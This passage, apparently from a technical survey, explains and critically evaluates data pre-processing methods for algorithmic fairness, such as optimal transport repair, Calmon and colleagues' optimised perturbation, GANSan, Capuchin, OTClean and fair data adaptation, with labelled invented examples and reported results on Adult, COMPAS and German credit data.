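| Disadvantaged | 20 | 29 | 26 (2/3), 35 (1/3) |
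| Disadvantaged | 40 | 49 | 43 (1/3), 52 (2/3) |
| Advantaged | 30 | 26 | 26 (all) |
| Advantaged | 45 | 39 | 35 (1/2), 43 (1/2) |
| Advantaged | 60 | 52 | 52 (all) |

After averaging, no value occurs in both groups, so income still identifies everyone's group in this sample. After splitting, each group has a third of its weight at 26, a sixth at 35, a sixth at 43 and a third at 52, so the two distributions are identical.

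Splitting makes the dataset longer. In del Barrio and colleagues' illustration, a group of four records and a group of seven each become ten weighted points. Anyone who trains a model on the result needs software that accepts weights. When a lender decides about one person, that person's copies may lead to different decisions. If they do, the lender must draw one copy at random or combine the decisions.

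The exact match also holds only for the sample being repaired. Two random samples from the same population differ by chance, and transport removes those differences along with the real ones. With many features, even the nearest record in the other group may be far away, so the repair can move records a long way even when both groups have the same underlying distribution.

Sampling error can also make a repair too weak. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a related approach that moves each group's model scores, instead of the features, towards a common distribution. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) tests transport of predictions and finds that noisy estimates can make the groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects too little. On law school data, small samples combined with strict fairness requirements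 raised the prediction error without bringing the groups any closer. The problem disappeared as the sample grew to 10,000. Predictions have only one dimension, so repairing many features probably requires more data.

### Results on the Adult data

del Barrio and colleagues tested their repairs on 29,825 records from the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. They used five numerical features: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 27,325 unrepaired records, then repaired the other 2,500 and gave them to the trained models.

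| Repair of the test records | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| All features together, averaged | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| All features together, split | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

(The ratio is the disparate impact ratio.) Splitting gave exact parity, as it must, and the lowest error of the three repairs. Reaching parity raised the logistic regression's error by only about a tenth of a percentage point. It raised the random forest's error by 3.7 points, which removed nearly all of that model's advantage over the logistic regression.

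Averaging did worse than repairing each feature separately, which is some evidence that how finite samples are handled matters as much here as whether features are repaired jointly or separately. This evidence is weak because, with 2,500 test records, the 95% confidence intervals for all six ratios after repair include 1.

Another limitation is that the models weren't trained on repaired records, so their errors measure how well an existing model predicts from them. The errors don't measure how much predictive information the repaired features still contain, which is what matters to someone training a new model on those features.

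For partial repair, del Barrio and colleagues looked for the lowest λ at which the confidence interval for the ratio met the 0.8 standard. They averaged the random repair over 100 runs.

| Model | Repair | λ needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.30 | 20.7% |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.55 | 21.4% |
| Random forest | Random | 0.50 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.50 | 20.8% |

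Random repair reached the standard with less error than geometric repair in both cases, by 0.7 and 1.5 points. In *Fair Learning*, a doctoral thesis on these methods, Gordaliza Pastor describes it as outperforming geometric repair. But on the random forest, geometric repair achieved higher ratios at high values of λ.

A λ of 0.3 also leaves 70% of the records unchanged, so the total variation distance is still 70% of its original size. The acceptable ratio therefore applies only to that logistic regression, and another model trained on the same data could treat men and women much more unequally.

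### Computing cost and newer methods

Transport on one feature needs only sorting. With several features, the exact calculation compares every record in one group with every record in the other, which means 100 million comparisons for two groups of 10,000. De-Diego and colleagues say that the time needed to recompute a plan grows with the cube of the number of records, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Adding an entropy term, which rewards plans that spread weight widely, makes an approximate solution faster to compute. But it also matches each record with many others, and averaging over them pulls values towards the middle.

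De-Diego and colleagues extend the map to unseen records to avoid recomputing the plan whenever new people arrive. They tested the method on the German credit data, with age split at 25 as the protected attribute and three kinds of classifier. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the disparate impact ratio improved clearly for at least one of the three. They repaired only the credit amount, which may explain both results, since the other features could still predict both the label and the person's age.

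Neural networks can also handle large datasets. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (Montesuma, 2026) trains one that works on small batches of records. One part of the network estimates how to match each group with a provisional barycentre, and these matches are used to improve the barycentre. Another part learns which way to move from any point between a group and the barycentre. To repair a record, the network moves it along these directions in 100 small steps. The same network works for any choice of group weights, so a user can decide after training how to divide the movement among the groups.

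Montesuma compared this repair with existing methods on Adult, COMPAS, a credit dataset and the NLSY, a US survey that follows people over many years. Existing methods that work directly on the records tended to give fairer results, while neural ones gave more accurate classifiers. One version of the new method had the best average rank for fairness, at 1.86 against 2.21 for the best existing method. Its average rank for accuracy was 3.94, close to the best existing figure of 3.53. Montesuma tried six versions and reported in full the one with the best balance of fairness and accuracy, so the comparison probably overstates the method's performance a little. Fairness was measured by the disparate impact ratio for one classifier. Because a neural network only approximates the barycentre, another classifier might still predict S from the repaired data even when that ratio is near 1.

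*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes moving features and labels together, towards a barycentre of the groups' joint distributions. This could fix the weakness in the coin example, because the matching would account for each person's label. But if the groups' base rates differ, making their joint distributions equal requires changing some labels, so the repair becomes partly relabelling.

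Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2025), in *From Ethical Declarations to Provable Independence*, declare the protected attribute in a formal vocabulary and use logical inference to list its proxies. They then look for the version of the features closest to the original, in average squared distance, that is independent of everything on the list. Such a version exists if the data vary continuously enough within each combination of listed values. Counts and yes/no features don't vary continuously, so the variation would have to come from random draws.

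Independence from the proxies is a much stricter requirement than independence from the group. If postcode were listed as a proxy for race, the lender in the first section would have to make its data independent of postcode, which is its only feature. Its predictions of repayment would then be right half the time, compared with 57% when it removed only the information postcode gave about race.

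## Learning a perturbation under limits on distortion

Optimal transport keeps the average change small, but it doesn't limit how far any one record may move. *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method that does. The user sets limits on discrimination and on changes to individuals. The method, which has no fixed target distribution, then searches all possible random changes to the records for the one that best preserves the data within those limits.

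### The optimisation

The search chooses the probabilities

p(x̃, ỹ | x, y, s),

which give the chance that a person in group s with features x and label y receives altered features x̃ and an altered label ỹ. Unlike the repairs described so far, this method may change labels as well as features. The optimisation has three parts.

- The objective is to minimise the difference between the joint distribution of (X̃, Ỹ) and that of (X, Y), pooled over all groups. The user chooses how to measure it, for instance by total variation distance.
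- The limit on discrimination requires | P(Ỹ = y | S = s) / P(Ỹ = y | S = s′) − 1 | ≤ ε for both labels and every pair of groups. With ε = 0.25, no group's rate can be below 0.8 of another's.
- The limit on distortion requires E[ δ((x, y), (X̃, Ỹ)) | x, y, s ] ≤ c, where δ is a cost that the user assigns to each possible change. A prohibitive cost rules a change out.

The distortion limit applies separately to every combination of group, features and label, so the method can't drastically change the records of a rare kind of person just because doing so barely affects the average. Without this limit, one solution would be to replace each record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The pooled distribution would stay the same and the groups would become identical, but the solution would be useless because the records would no longer describe the people they belong to.

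Every distribution in the problem is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, so both limits are linear inequalities. If the measure of difference is convex, as total variation is, the whole problem is convex and standard software can find a global optimum.

### An example with three credit bands

Suppose a lender has two equally large groups and one feature, a credit band. In both groups, 20% of people in the low band repay, 50% in the medium band and 80% in the high band. (The figures are invented.)

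| Group | Low | Medium | High | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 50% | 30% | 20% | 41% |
| Advantaged | 20% | 30% | 50% | 59% |

The higher repayment rate is 1.44 times the lower one, so the unaltered data satisfy the discrimination limit only if ε is at least 0.44. Let a move of one band cost 1, forbid moves of two bands, and give everyone who moves the repayment chance of their new band. (In an earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), the researchers suggest fixing the relation between features and labels in this way when models can't use S.)

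With c = 0.2, at most a fifth of the people in any band of either group can move. Keeping the overall distribution of bands unchanged requires one advantaged person to move down for each disadvantaged person who moves up between the same two bands. Only 6% of the advantaged group can move from medium to low, so only 6% of the disadvantaged group can move from low to medium. The same limit applies between medium and high. The repayment rates become 44.6% and 55.4%.

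| Budget c | Smallest ε with no change in the overall distribution | Smallest ε possible | Total variation distance from the original at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A user who sets c = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 gets no solution and has to relax one of the two.

The discrimination limit applies to the labels, so it is weaker than requiring the features to be independent of group. In the first row, with the overall distribution unchanged, the ratio of repayment rates is just above 0.8. But 26% of the disadvantaged group and 44% of the advantaged group are now in the high band, so a model that approves only the high band has a disparate impact ratio of 0.59.

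### Changing labels without removing proxies

If the labels can change freely, the method may leave the proxies unchanged. In the example, with 100 people from each group, the medium band contains 30 people from each group, 15 of whom repaid. The method could switch nine of the disadvantaged defaulters in this band to "repaid" and nine of the advantaged repayers to "defaulted". Both groups would then have an overall repayment rate of 50%. The measured loss would be zero because the pooled distribution of bands and labels would not change.

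A model trained on these data without S learns the same rule as before and treats the groups just as unequally. If it receives S, it learns that 80% of disadvantaged people and 20% of advantaged people in the medium band repay, so it can even out the overall rates by treating people in the same band differently.

This is why Calmon and colleagues' guarantee covers models that use S and closely reproduce the altered label probabilities. They accept that such models may count as disparate treatment. If models can't use S, the guarantee requires the altered label to depend on S only through the altered features. This makes the problem non-convex, so a search may stop at a solution that isn't the best. Fixing the relation between features and labels, as in the example, restores convexity but may leave no solution within the limits.

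### Why the features must be few and coarse

The method needs a probability for every possible change to a record, so users have to divide numerical features into a few categories. The first COMPAS experiment used three age bands, three levels of prior offences and two degrees of charge. With the binary label, that makes 36 kinds of record. Each can occur in any of four groups and change into any of the 36, which gives 5,184 probabilities. A dataset with ten features of five values each, a binary label and two groups would need about 760 trillion.

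The method also treats the observed frequencies as the true ones. On new data, both the discrimination and the loss of utility can exceed their planned values by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the number of records. Calmon and colleagues note that this error depends on the number of combinations and the frequency of the rarest one, and they recommend merging categories when data are scarce. Merging discards predictive information before the optimisation begins, and the objective doesn't include that loss.

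Gambs and Ngueveu (2022), in *Fair mapping*, object that in practice someone has to set a penalty for each unacceptable change, often without fully understanding how the features relate to one another.

### Results on COMPAS and Adult

The earlier version of the paper reports the COMPAS experiment in most detail. It used about 5,000 records, with groups defined by race and sex. Moving one category in age or prior offences counted as a distortion of 1, and changing the degree of the charge or deleting a recorded reoffence counted as 2. Adding a reoffence, or jumping two categories, counted as 10,000. The limits were ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5.

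| Group | Recorded as reoffending, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Caucasian men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Caucasian women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The distortion penalties practically ruled out raising any group's reoffending rate, so the men's rates had to fall to within 10% of the lowest rate, that of Caucasian women. Most of this correction came from changing recorded outcomes. For young African American men who had reoffended, the most common change was to delete the reoffence, and the next most common was to move them into the 25–45 age band.

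The published settings don't quite fit these figures. Lowering the rate from 59.3% to 40.4% requires deleting the reoffence from the records of at least 32% of the African American men who had one, but a distortion limit of 0.5, with each deletion counted as 2, allows only 25%. The experiment must have used a lower value for each deletion or a higher limit than the text states.

On the Adult dataset, with age in decades, education in years and ε = 0.15, the total variation distance between the original and altered data was only 0.007. The changes mainly raised the share of high incomes among women, especially well-educated older women, and lowered it slightly among men. Neither experiment measured how well a model predicts from the altered data.

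In the conference version, Calmon and colleagues trained logistic regressions and random forests on altered versions of 7,214 COMPAS records with three features and 32,561 Adult records with two. They set ε to 0.05 and 0.1. Discrimination in the models' predictions fell close to those values on COMPAS and moved towards them on Adult. The AUC fell on both datasets, by amounts that the paper shows only in graphs. Dropping race from COMPAS barely reduced accuracy but left much of the discrimination in place.

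Calmon and colleagues also tested learned fair representations, a 2013 method that describes each person by how closely they resemble a few prototypes. On COMPAS it reduced discrimination with a smaller loss in AUC than their own method, but on Adult, with its recommended settings, it reduced discrimination only a little. They don't claim that either method is better, since both can trade fairness for accuracy. They suggest that the older method did well on COMPAS because it could search freely among representations, while theirs had to keep the original columns and respect the distortion limits.

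### Networks that edit records in their original columns

Neural networks can alter records with many features without listing every possible change. Most adversarial methods for fairness replace the columns with an abstract code, a list of numbers that only a model trained on such codes can use. Others return a record with the same columns, which people can read and existing models can accept. A job applicant could alter their own record this way before sending it.

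GANSan, which Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, keeps the columns. One network receives a person's features, label and group, plus some random noise, and returns altered features and an altered label. A second network learns to predict S from the result. The first network trains on a list of losses:

- (1 − w) |xⱼ − x̃ⱼ| for each feature j, and the same for the label;
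- w (½ − BER), where BER is the second network's balanced error rate.

A weight w near 1 puts almost all the emphasis on hiding S. The second network trains on 50 batches for every batch the first one trains on, so it stays a strong opponent. When Aïvodji and colleagues combined all the changes into a single average, the editing network gave everybody the same record, which hides S perfectly but makes the data useless. They therefore apply the losses one at a time.

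They tested the output with classifiers not used in the training. On Adult, with sex as S and w = 0.9875, the balanced error rate rose from 0.16 to 0.48 for gradient boosting (an ensemble of decision trees), from 0.18 to 0.48 for a neural network and from 0.14 to 0.47 for a support vector machine. These are large improvements, but they fall short of Feldman and colleagues' threshold for low approval rates. About 11% of the women in the data have high incomes, and for a model that gives 11% of women a positive prediction, the threshold requires the lowest balanced error rate to be above 0.486.

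The protection was weaker on the German credit dataset, where the support vector machine's balanced error rate rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 even at the strongest setting in the paper's table.

The next table gives gradient boosting's results on Adult for four uses of the altered data.

| Use | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original data throughout | 86.3% | 17.1 points |
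| Altered features and labels throughout | 96.5% | 4.5 points |
| Altered features, original labels | 91.2% | 5.3 points |
| Model trained on altered data, used on original records | 72.4% | 11.1 points |
| Model trained on original data, used on altered records | 83.1% | 3.5 points |

Accuracy rises in two of the rows, which is odd because hiding information shouldn't make incomes easier to predict. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that the altered records are more consistent with their labels and less varied. A simpler explanation is that the editing network receives the label as an input and can write information about it into the features. A lender doesn't know whether a new applicant will repay, so the 91.2% is a poor guide to performance in use. The 83.1% may be too high for the same reason.

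Equal positive rates also didn't produce equal error rates. With altered features and original labels, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates grew from 8 to 15 percentage points for gradient boosting.

The edits can produce records that contradict themselves. In one of the most heavily altered records, the education category changed from high school graduate to doctorate, while the column that codes education as a number fell to 7.7, below the code for finishing high school. The loss compares each column with its original value but does not require the columns to agree with one another.

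### Moving records to the advantaged group's distribution

Fair Mapping tries to avoid unrealistic records by using a distribution that exists. Its network should leave the advantaged group's records alone and make everyone else's look as if they came from that group. Gambs and Ngueveu train it to minimise

w₁R − w₂M − w₃V + w₄(½ − BER).

- R is the average change to the advantaged group's records.
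- M is the probability, according to a classifier trained on the original data, that the altered disadvantaged records belong to the advantaged group.
- V is the score that another network gives to the altered disadvantaged records, higher when they resemble the advantaged group's. It is based on the Wasserstein distance.
- BER is the balanced error rate of a network that predicts S from the advantaged group's original records and the other groups' altered ones.

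The last term is necessary because a classifier may still be able to guess S even when every record resembles members of the advantaged group. For example, if that group has two clusters and the network moves all other records into one of them, the classifier can use the resulting imbalance.

After training, the network doesn't need a new person's group as input, so it processes everyone's records. The table gives the lowest balanced error rate among three types of classifier that Gambs and Ngueveu trained to predict S. The last column gives the results when the advantaged group's records were left unchanged.

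| Data and protected attribute | Guessing | Original data | All records processed | Advantaged records untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Adult, race and sex (four groups) | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| German credit, age | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Synthetic hiring data, sex | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

On the Adult dataset, sex remained easy to predict after processing. When the network altered only women's records, classifiers predicted sex with 96% accuracy, compared with 85% on the unrepaired data. This is probably because the network leaves traces in the records it processes, such as fractional ages, and here those traces would appear only in women's records.

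Accuracy in predicting the label stayed near its original level on Adult and German credit but fell sharply on the synthetic data. The result on Adult is less impressive because the features kept so much information about sex. The method was also unstable. The settings that reached a balanced error rate of 0.33 on Adult during tuning averaged only 0.26 in cross-validation.

Gambs and Ngueveu compared several other methods on the same data, including the AIF360 version of Feldman and colleagues' repair. On Adult, this repair didn't make sex harder to predict, and some settings made it easier. This is consistent with quantile repair working poorly on tied values and on information carried by several features together.

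### Rewriting text records

When the records are texts, such as job applications, a language model can serve as the editing network. The distortion limit then has to apply to changes in meaning. For example, changing "captained a women's chess team" to "captained a chess team" removes the obvious clue to the applicant's sex and keeps the evidence of leadership. Other wording may still reveal the applicant's sex, so rewritten texts need the same audit as altered columns. Only instructing the model to remove signs of sex sets no measurable limit on what remains or on what else changes, and a rewrite that adds or drops a qualification could alter the hiring decision.

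### Changing only the disadvantaged group's records

*Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) addresses a narrower problem: how to repair a model that performs worse for one group when the organisation that bought it can't retrain it. The method alters only that group's records before the model receives them. The other group's results stay the same, and members of the first group have a reason to disclose their membership because the changes help them on average.

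Giving the disadvantaged group the other group's feature distribution may not reduce the disparity between them. In one constructed example, a model has a false positive rate of 46% in the disadvantaged group and 21% in the other. If the disadvantaged group had the other group's feature distribution, its rate would rise to 65%, because the same features predict the label differently in the two groups.

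They search for a better distribution in small steps.

1. For each record in the group, they estimate how much the gap would change if records like it became slightly more common. If the goal is demographic parity, this depends only on how the model's prediction for the record compares with the group's average.
2. They give more weight to records that would narrow the gap and less to those that would widen it.
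3. They draw a new sample with these weights and measure the gap again, stopping when it no longer falls.
4. They use optimal transport to find the cheapest random changes that turn the group's original records into the final sample.

In the last step, the user can assign a very large penalty to some changes, for example to keep marital status fixed. The experiments used plain squared distance and a logistic regression model. A negative gap means the altered group ended up better off than the other.

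| Data | Rate to equalise | Group altered | Gap before | Gap after | Group's AUC before | Group's AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Negative predictions | Women | 17.8 points | −0.7 | 0.895 | 0.758 |
| Adult | False negatives | Women | 16.1 points | 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| Adult | False positives | Men | 9.8 points | 0.2 | 0.829 | 0.714 |
| COMPAS | Negative predictions | White | 7.9 points | 1.8 | 0.704 | 0.667 |
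| COMPAS | False negatives | White | 13.7 points | 8.8 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| COMPAS | False positives | Non-white | 8.7 points | −2.9 | 0.732 | 0.680 |

To equalize the rates of negative predictions on Adult, the method raised the share of women recorded as married from 18% to 39%, and women's AUC fell by 0.137. Wang and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minor, which is fair for the false negative rates but not for this drop.

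The altered records suit one model and one measure of fairness. They aren't meant to hide S, and another model could treat the groups very differently. The changes are also random, so a refused loan applicant might succeed by applying again, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Preprocessors with and without S as an input

Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, also keep the model fixed and ask how fair random changes to its inputs could make it. They choose p(x̃ | x), or p(x̃ | x, s) if the preprocessor may use S, to minimise the difference between the groups' predictions among people with the same label, while keeping the expected loss from prediction errors below a limit D. The problem is convex, and is a linear programme if the difference is measured by total variation.

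This limit applies only to predictions, so the records can change without restriction. The comparison with post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's yes-or-no predictions using S, relies on this freedom. A preprocessor can replace any such adjustment if and only if the model is certain to approve some record x₁ and certain to refuse some record x₀. To turn a refusal into an approval, the preprocessor swaps the person's record for x₁. Under further conditions, a preprocessor that uses S can achieve lower error and less discrimination than the most accurate post-processor. The altered records may no longer describe anyone, so this result applies to controlling one model and is of little help in producing a usable dataset.

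Access to S can only help, because a preprocessor is free to ignore it. The lender's postcodes show how much it can matter. Suppose the lender doesn't know anyone's race, records each northerner as southern with probability a, and records each southerner as northern with probability b. If the model approves recorded southerners, the difference between the groups' approval rates is

0.6 (1 − a − b).

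This is zero only when a + b = 1. Northerners and southerners are then equally likely to be recorded as southern, so the altered postcode contains no information about the real one. Predictions of repayment are then right half the time. When the lender knew each person's race, it could equalise the approval rates and still be right for 57% of borrowers.

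## Repair that keeps the group differences judged legitimate

Full repair removes every difference between the groups, including differences that a decision-maker may be entitled to use. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied for graduate study, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) recounts that women had tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants, and that within departments admission rates slightly favoured women. If choice of department is a fair reason for different outcomes, a repair should leave that feature unchanged and alter only the others.

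### Full and conditional repair of the same applicants

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to two departments. Physics admits 60% of its applicants and English 20%, whatever their sex. Eighty of the men choose physics and 80 of the women choose English, so 52% of the men and 28% of the women get in. The form also asks whether applicants play chess, which is more common among the men in both departments. (All these figures are invented.)

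| Sex | Department | Plays chess | Original | Conditional repair | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Physics | Yes | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Women | Physics | No | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| Women | English | Yes | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Women | English | No | 64 | 56 | 35 |
| Men | Physics | Yes | 64 | 56 | 35 |
| Men | Physics | No | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Men | English | Yes | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| Men | English | No | 6 | 14 | 35 |

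Full repair gives both sexes the same joint distribution of department and chess playing, by recording 30 women who chose English as physics applicants and 30 men who chose physics as English applicants. Conditional repair keeps everyone in the department they chose and equalises the rate of chess playing between the sexes within each department, so that 70% of physics applicants and 30% of English applicants of each sex play. The overall rates still differ, at 38% for women and 62% for men, but once an applicant's department is known, knowing whether they play chess gives no further information about their sex.

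A model that approves physics applicants and refuses English ones matches 70% of the original admission decisions, and conditional repair doesn't change that. After full repair, 48% of applicants recorded as physics and 32% of those recorded as English had been admitted, assuming applicants whose recorded department changed were admitted at the usual rate for their real department. A model that uses only department can then do no better than refusing everybody, which matches 60% of the decisions.

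The more accurate model approves 20% of women and 80% of men, a much wider gap than in the original admissions. Conditional repair allows a group difference to affect a model's decisions but doesn't limit the size of that effect.

### Admissible features and conditional independence

Salimi and colleagues call a feature admissible if the protected attribute may legitimately influence the decision through it. Here department is admissible and chess is not. Write X_A for the admissible features and X_I for the inadmissible ones. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. For repaired features, the requirement is

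p(x̃_I | x_A, s) = p(x̃_I | x_A).

The independence argument from the first section then applies separately to each value of the admissible features. If a model receives only X_A and X̃_I,

p(ŷ | x_A, s) = ∫ p(ŷ | x_A, x̃_I) p(x̃_I | x_A) dx̃_I,

and the right-hand side doesn't contain s. Approval rates can differ between the groups overall, but only because the groups differ in X_A. If no feature is admissible, this is full repair, and if all of them are, the data stay as they are.

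Comparing applicants within departments can also reveal discrimination that overall admission rates don't show. In an example from Salimi and colleagues, one department admits 80% of its male applicants and 20% of its female ones, and another does the reverse. If 20% of the men and 80% of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the college admits 32% of each sex and so satisfies demographic parity, even though both departments discriminate.

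### Causal database repair

Salimi and colleagues' system, Capuchin, changes the training data so that, among people with the same admissible features, the label is independent of the inadmissible features and of S. The features may still reveal S, so the guarantee, like that of Calmon and colleagues' method, covers only models that closely reproduce the label probabilities.

Capuchin adds and removes whole records. Suppose a small department had seven past applicants and admitted both chess players but only three of the five others. The counts follow an example that Salimi and colleagues give with abstract values.

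| Record | Original | Cap-MS | Cap-MF | Independent coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chess, admitted | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.57 |
| No chess, refused | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| Chess, admitted | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| Chess, refused | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Admission rate after repair | | 50% | 67% | 71% |

In each repaired column, chess players and others have the same admission rate. The variants reach it differently.

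Cap-MS uses a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies every compulsory rule while breaking as few optional ones as possible. The compulsory rules concern combinations of values. For example, if a department has a chess player and a refused applicant, it must also have a refused chess player. The optional rules are that existing records stay and absent ones stay absent, and each violation adds a penalty of 1. The only additions the solver needs to consider are records that recombine values already present in the department.

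Because the solver tracks only whether a record is present, Cap-MS numbers identical records to tell them apart. The method is meant to find the smallest possible repair, but it doesn't always do so. The published repair changes three records, whereas adding one admitted non-player and one refused player would change only two and give everyone an admission rate of two thirds. The copy numbers rule out this smaller repair because they force each department to have equal numbers of admitted and refused applicants, unless all are admitted or all are refused.

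Cap-MF (MF stands for matrix factorisation) arranges each department's counts in a table with one row for players and one for non-players. Independence means that one row is a multiple of the other, and Cap-MF finds the table with this property that is closest to the original counts by squared difference. Independent coupling, a simpler method, multiplies each row total by each column total and divides by the department's number of applicants, which preserves the department's original admission rate.

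Salimi and colleagues tested Capuchin on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute. They treated marital status as inadmissible and features such as education, occupation and hours as admissible. Marital status is a problem in this dataset because married people's recorded income is household income, and the data include more married men than married women. They measured discrimination with an odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds of a positive prediction among people with the same admissible features. A value of 1 means no discrimination. A partial version of Cap-MS, which enforced only some of the compulsory rules, removed almost half of the discrimination and reduced accuracy by 1%.

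The repairs reduced discrimination about as much as dropping sex and marital status did, with much higher accuracy. Salimi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to enforcing independence only approximately, and *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) gives the same explanation. This weakens the result, because after an exact repair marital status would not help predict the label once the admissible features were known. The extra accuracy therefore probably comes from dependence that the repair was supposed to remove. Repair still has an advantage over dropping when an organisation has to release every column.

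They also compared Capuchin with the repairs of Feldman and Calmon on coarsened data. On COMPAS, both older methods made overall rates more equal but increased the disparity among people with the same admissible features, though the increase wasn't always statistically significant. Capuchin was generally more accurate. But the experiment repaired only the training records, and the older methods are designed to change new records too, so it probably understates how well those methods can perform.

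### OTClean

Capuchin counts the records it adds or removes, so it doesn't distinguish a small change to a person's features from a large one. Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, use optimal transport to make that distinction. OTClean searches over random changes to the records for the cheapest set that produces conditional independence:

minimise E[c(x, x̃)], subject to the altered data satisfying the condition.

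The user chooses the cost c. In their fairness experiments, Pirhadi and colleagues required the inadmissible features to be independent of S given the admissible ones, and set c so that only the inadmissible features change and the labels keep their values. This corresponds to the conditional repair of chess in the admissions example.

Suppose a department has two women, one of whom plays chess, and two men who don't. One repair is to record one of the men as a player. A fixed rule can't do this, because the men's records are identical and it would have to change both or neither. OTClean can change each with probability one half. In a large dataset, about half of such records would change and the condition would hold approximately. (Pirhadi and colleagues say that no fixed rule can repair their version of this example by changing one value. In fact, a rule could delete the woman's chess,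 but then the column would be the same for everyone and useless for prediction.)

The exact problem is hard to solve because conditional independence requires products of unknown probabilities to be equal. A faster version, FastOTClean, starts from a distribution that satisfies this independence and alternates between two steps.

1. It finds a cheap transport plan from the original data to approximately that distribution, using the entropy term described in the section on optimal transport.
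2. It replaces the target with a nearby distribution that satisfies the condition, using the same kind of table factorisation as Cap-MF.

The procedure converges, but possibly to a solution that isn't the cheapest.

On Adult and COMPAS, Pirhadi and colleagues report models at least as fair as Capuchin's and with a higher AUC, although they show the values only in plots. Cap-MS had an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, in every round of one experiment. OTClean was slow. With ordinary distance as the cost, it took 1,229 seconds on Adult, against 66 for Cap-MF. Its running time depends mainly on how many combinations of values the columns in the condition can take, so adding columns affects it more than adding people.

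### Fair data adaptation

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) estimate what a person's features would have been if the person had belonged to the other group. This requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In their example, sex affects education and salary, education affects salary, and these features affect whether someone repays a loan.

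The method works along the arrows. For a woman with education x₁ and salary x₂, it chooses x̃₁ and then x̃₂ so that

P(X₁ ≥ x₁ | woman) = P(X₁ ≥ x̃₁ | man),

P(X₂ ≥ x₂ | X₁ = x₁, woman) = P(X₂ ≥ x̃₂ | X₁ = x̃₁, man).

In an invented example, a woman has 14 years of education, which is more than 60% of women have, and the man at the same rank among men has 15. She earns £30,000, which is more than 70% of women with 14 years of education earn. The man at that rank among men with 15 years of education earns £38,000. Her adapted record therefore has 15 years of education and a salary of £38,000, while men's records stay the same.

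Plečko and Meinshausen call admissible features "resolving". If education is resolving, the woman keeps her 14 years of education, and her salary becomes that of the man at the 70th percentile among men with 14 years, say £35,000. The user has decided to allow the remaining £3,000 difference.

Like Johndrow and Lum's sequential repair, the method ranks people among those who match on earlier features and breaks ties at random. But it preserves the relationship between education and salary found among men, because it uses the salaries of men with the adapted level of education.

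Unlike most repairs, it also adapts the labels. Plečko and Meinshausen show why with an example. A feature X is 0.5 higher in one group because of S, and the label equals half of X plus noise. S also affects a resolving feature R, which has no effect on the label. Subtracting 0.5 from the higher group's X gives a repaired feature X̃, but leaves a gap of 0.25 in the label that X̃ can't explain. A regression on X̃ and R then gives weight to R, because R helps reveal the group. The same can happen with any conditional repair that leaves labels unchanged, including OTClean. Once the inadmissible proxies are gone, a model may rely more heavily on the admissible ones.

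The assumption that people would keep their rank in the other group cannot be tested, as Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge, because nobody can observe the same person in both groups. They defend it on the grounds that keeping ranks is the smallest change that matches the distributions. They also prove that the guarantee for groups holds even if the assumption is wrong, though the guarantee for individuals then fails. With no resolving features, for example, demographic parity still holds. Both guarantees assume that the causal graph is right.

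### LatentPre and incomplete features

A causal graph is often unavailable. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, try to do without one by estimating the joint distribution of the data from small, overlapping sets of columns and allowing only acceptable features to influence the label. They argue that a repair that only enforces conditional independence can distort real relationships. In their example about hiring for manual work, such a repair produces data in which every man is strong and every woman weak, while CausalPre keeps the variation within each sex.

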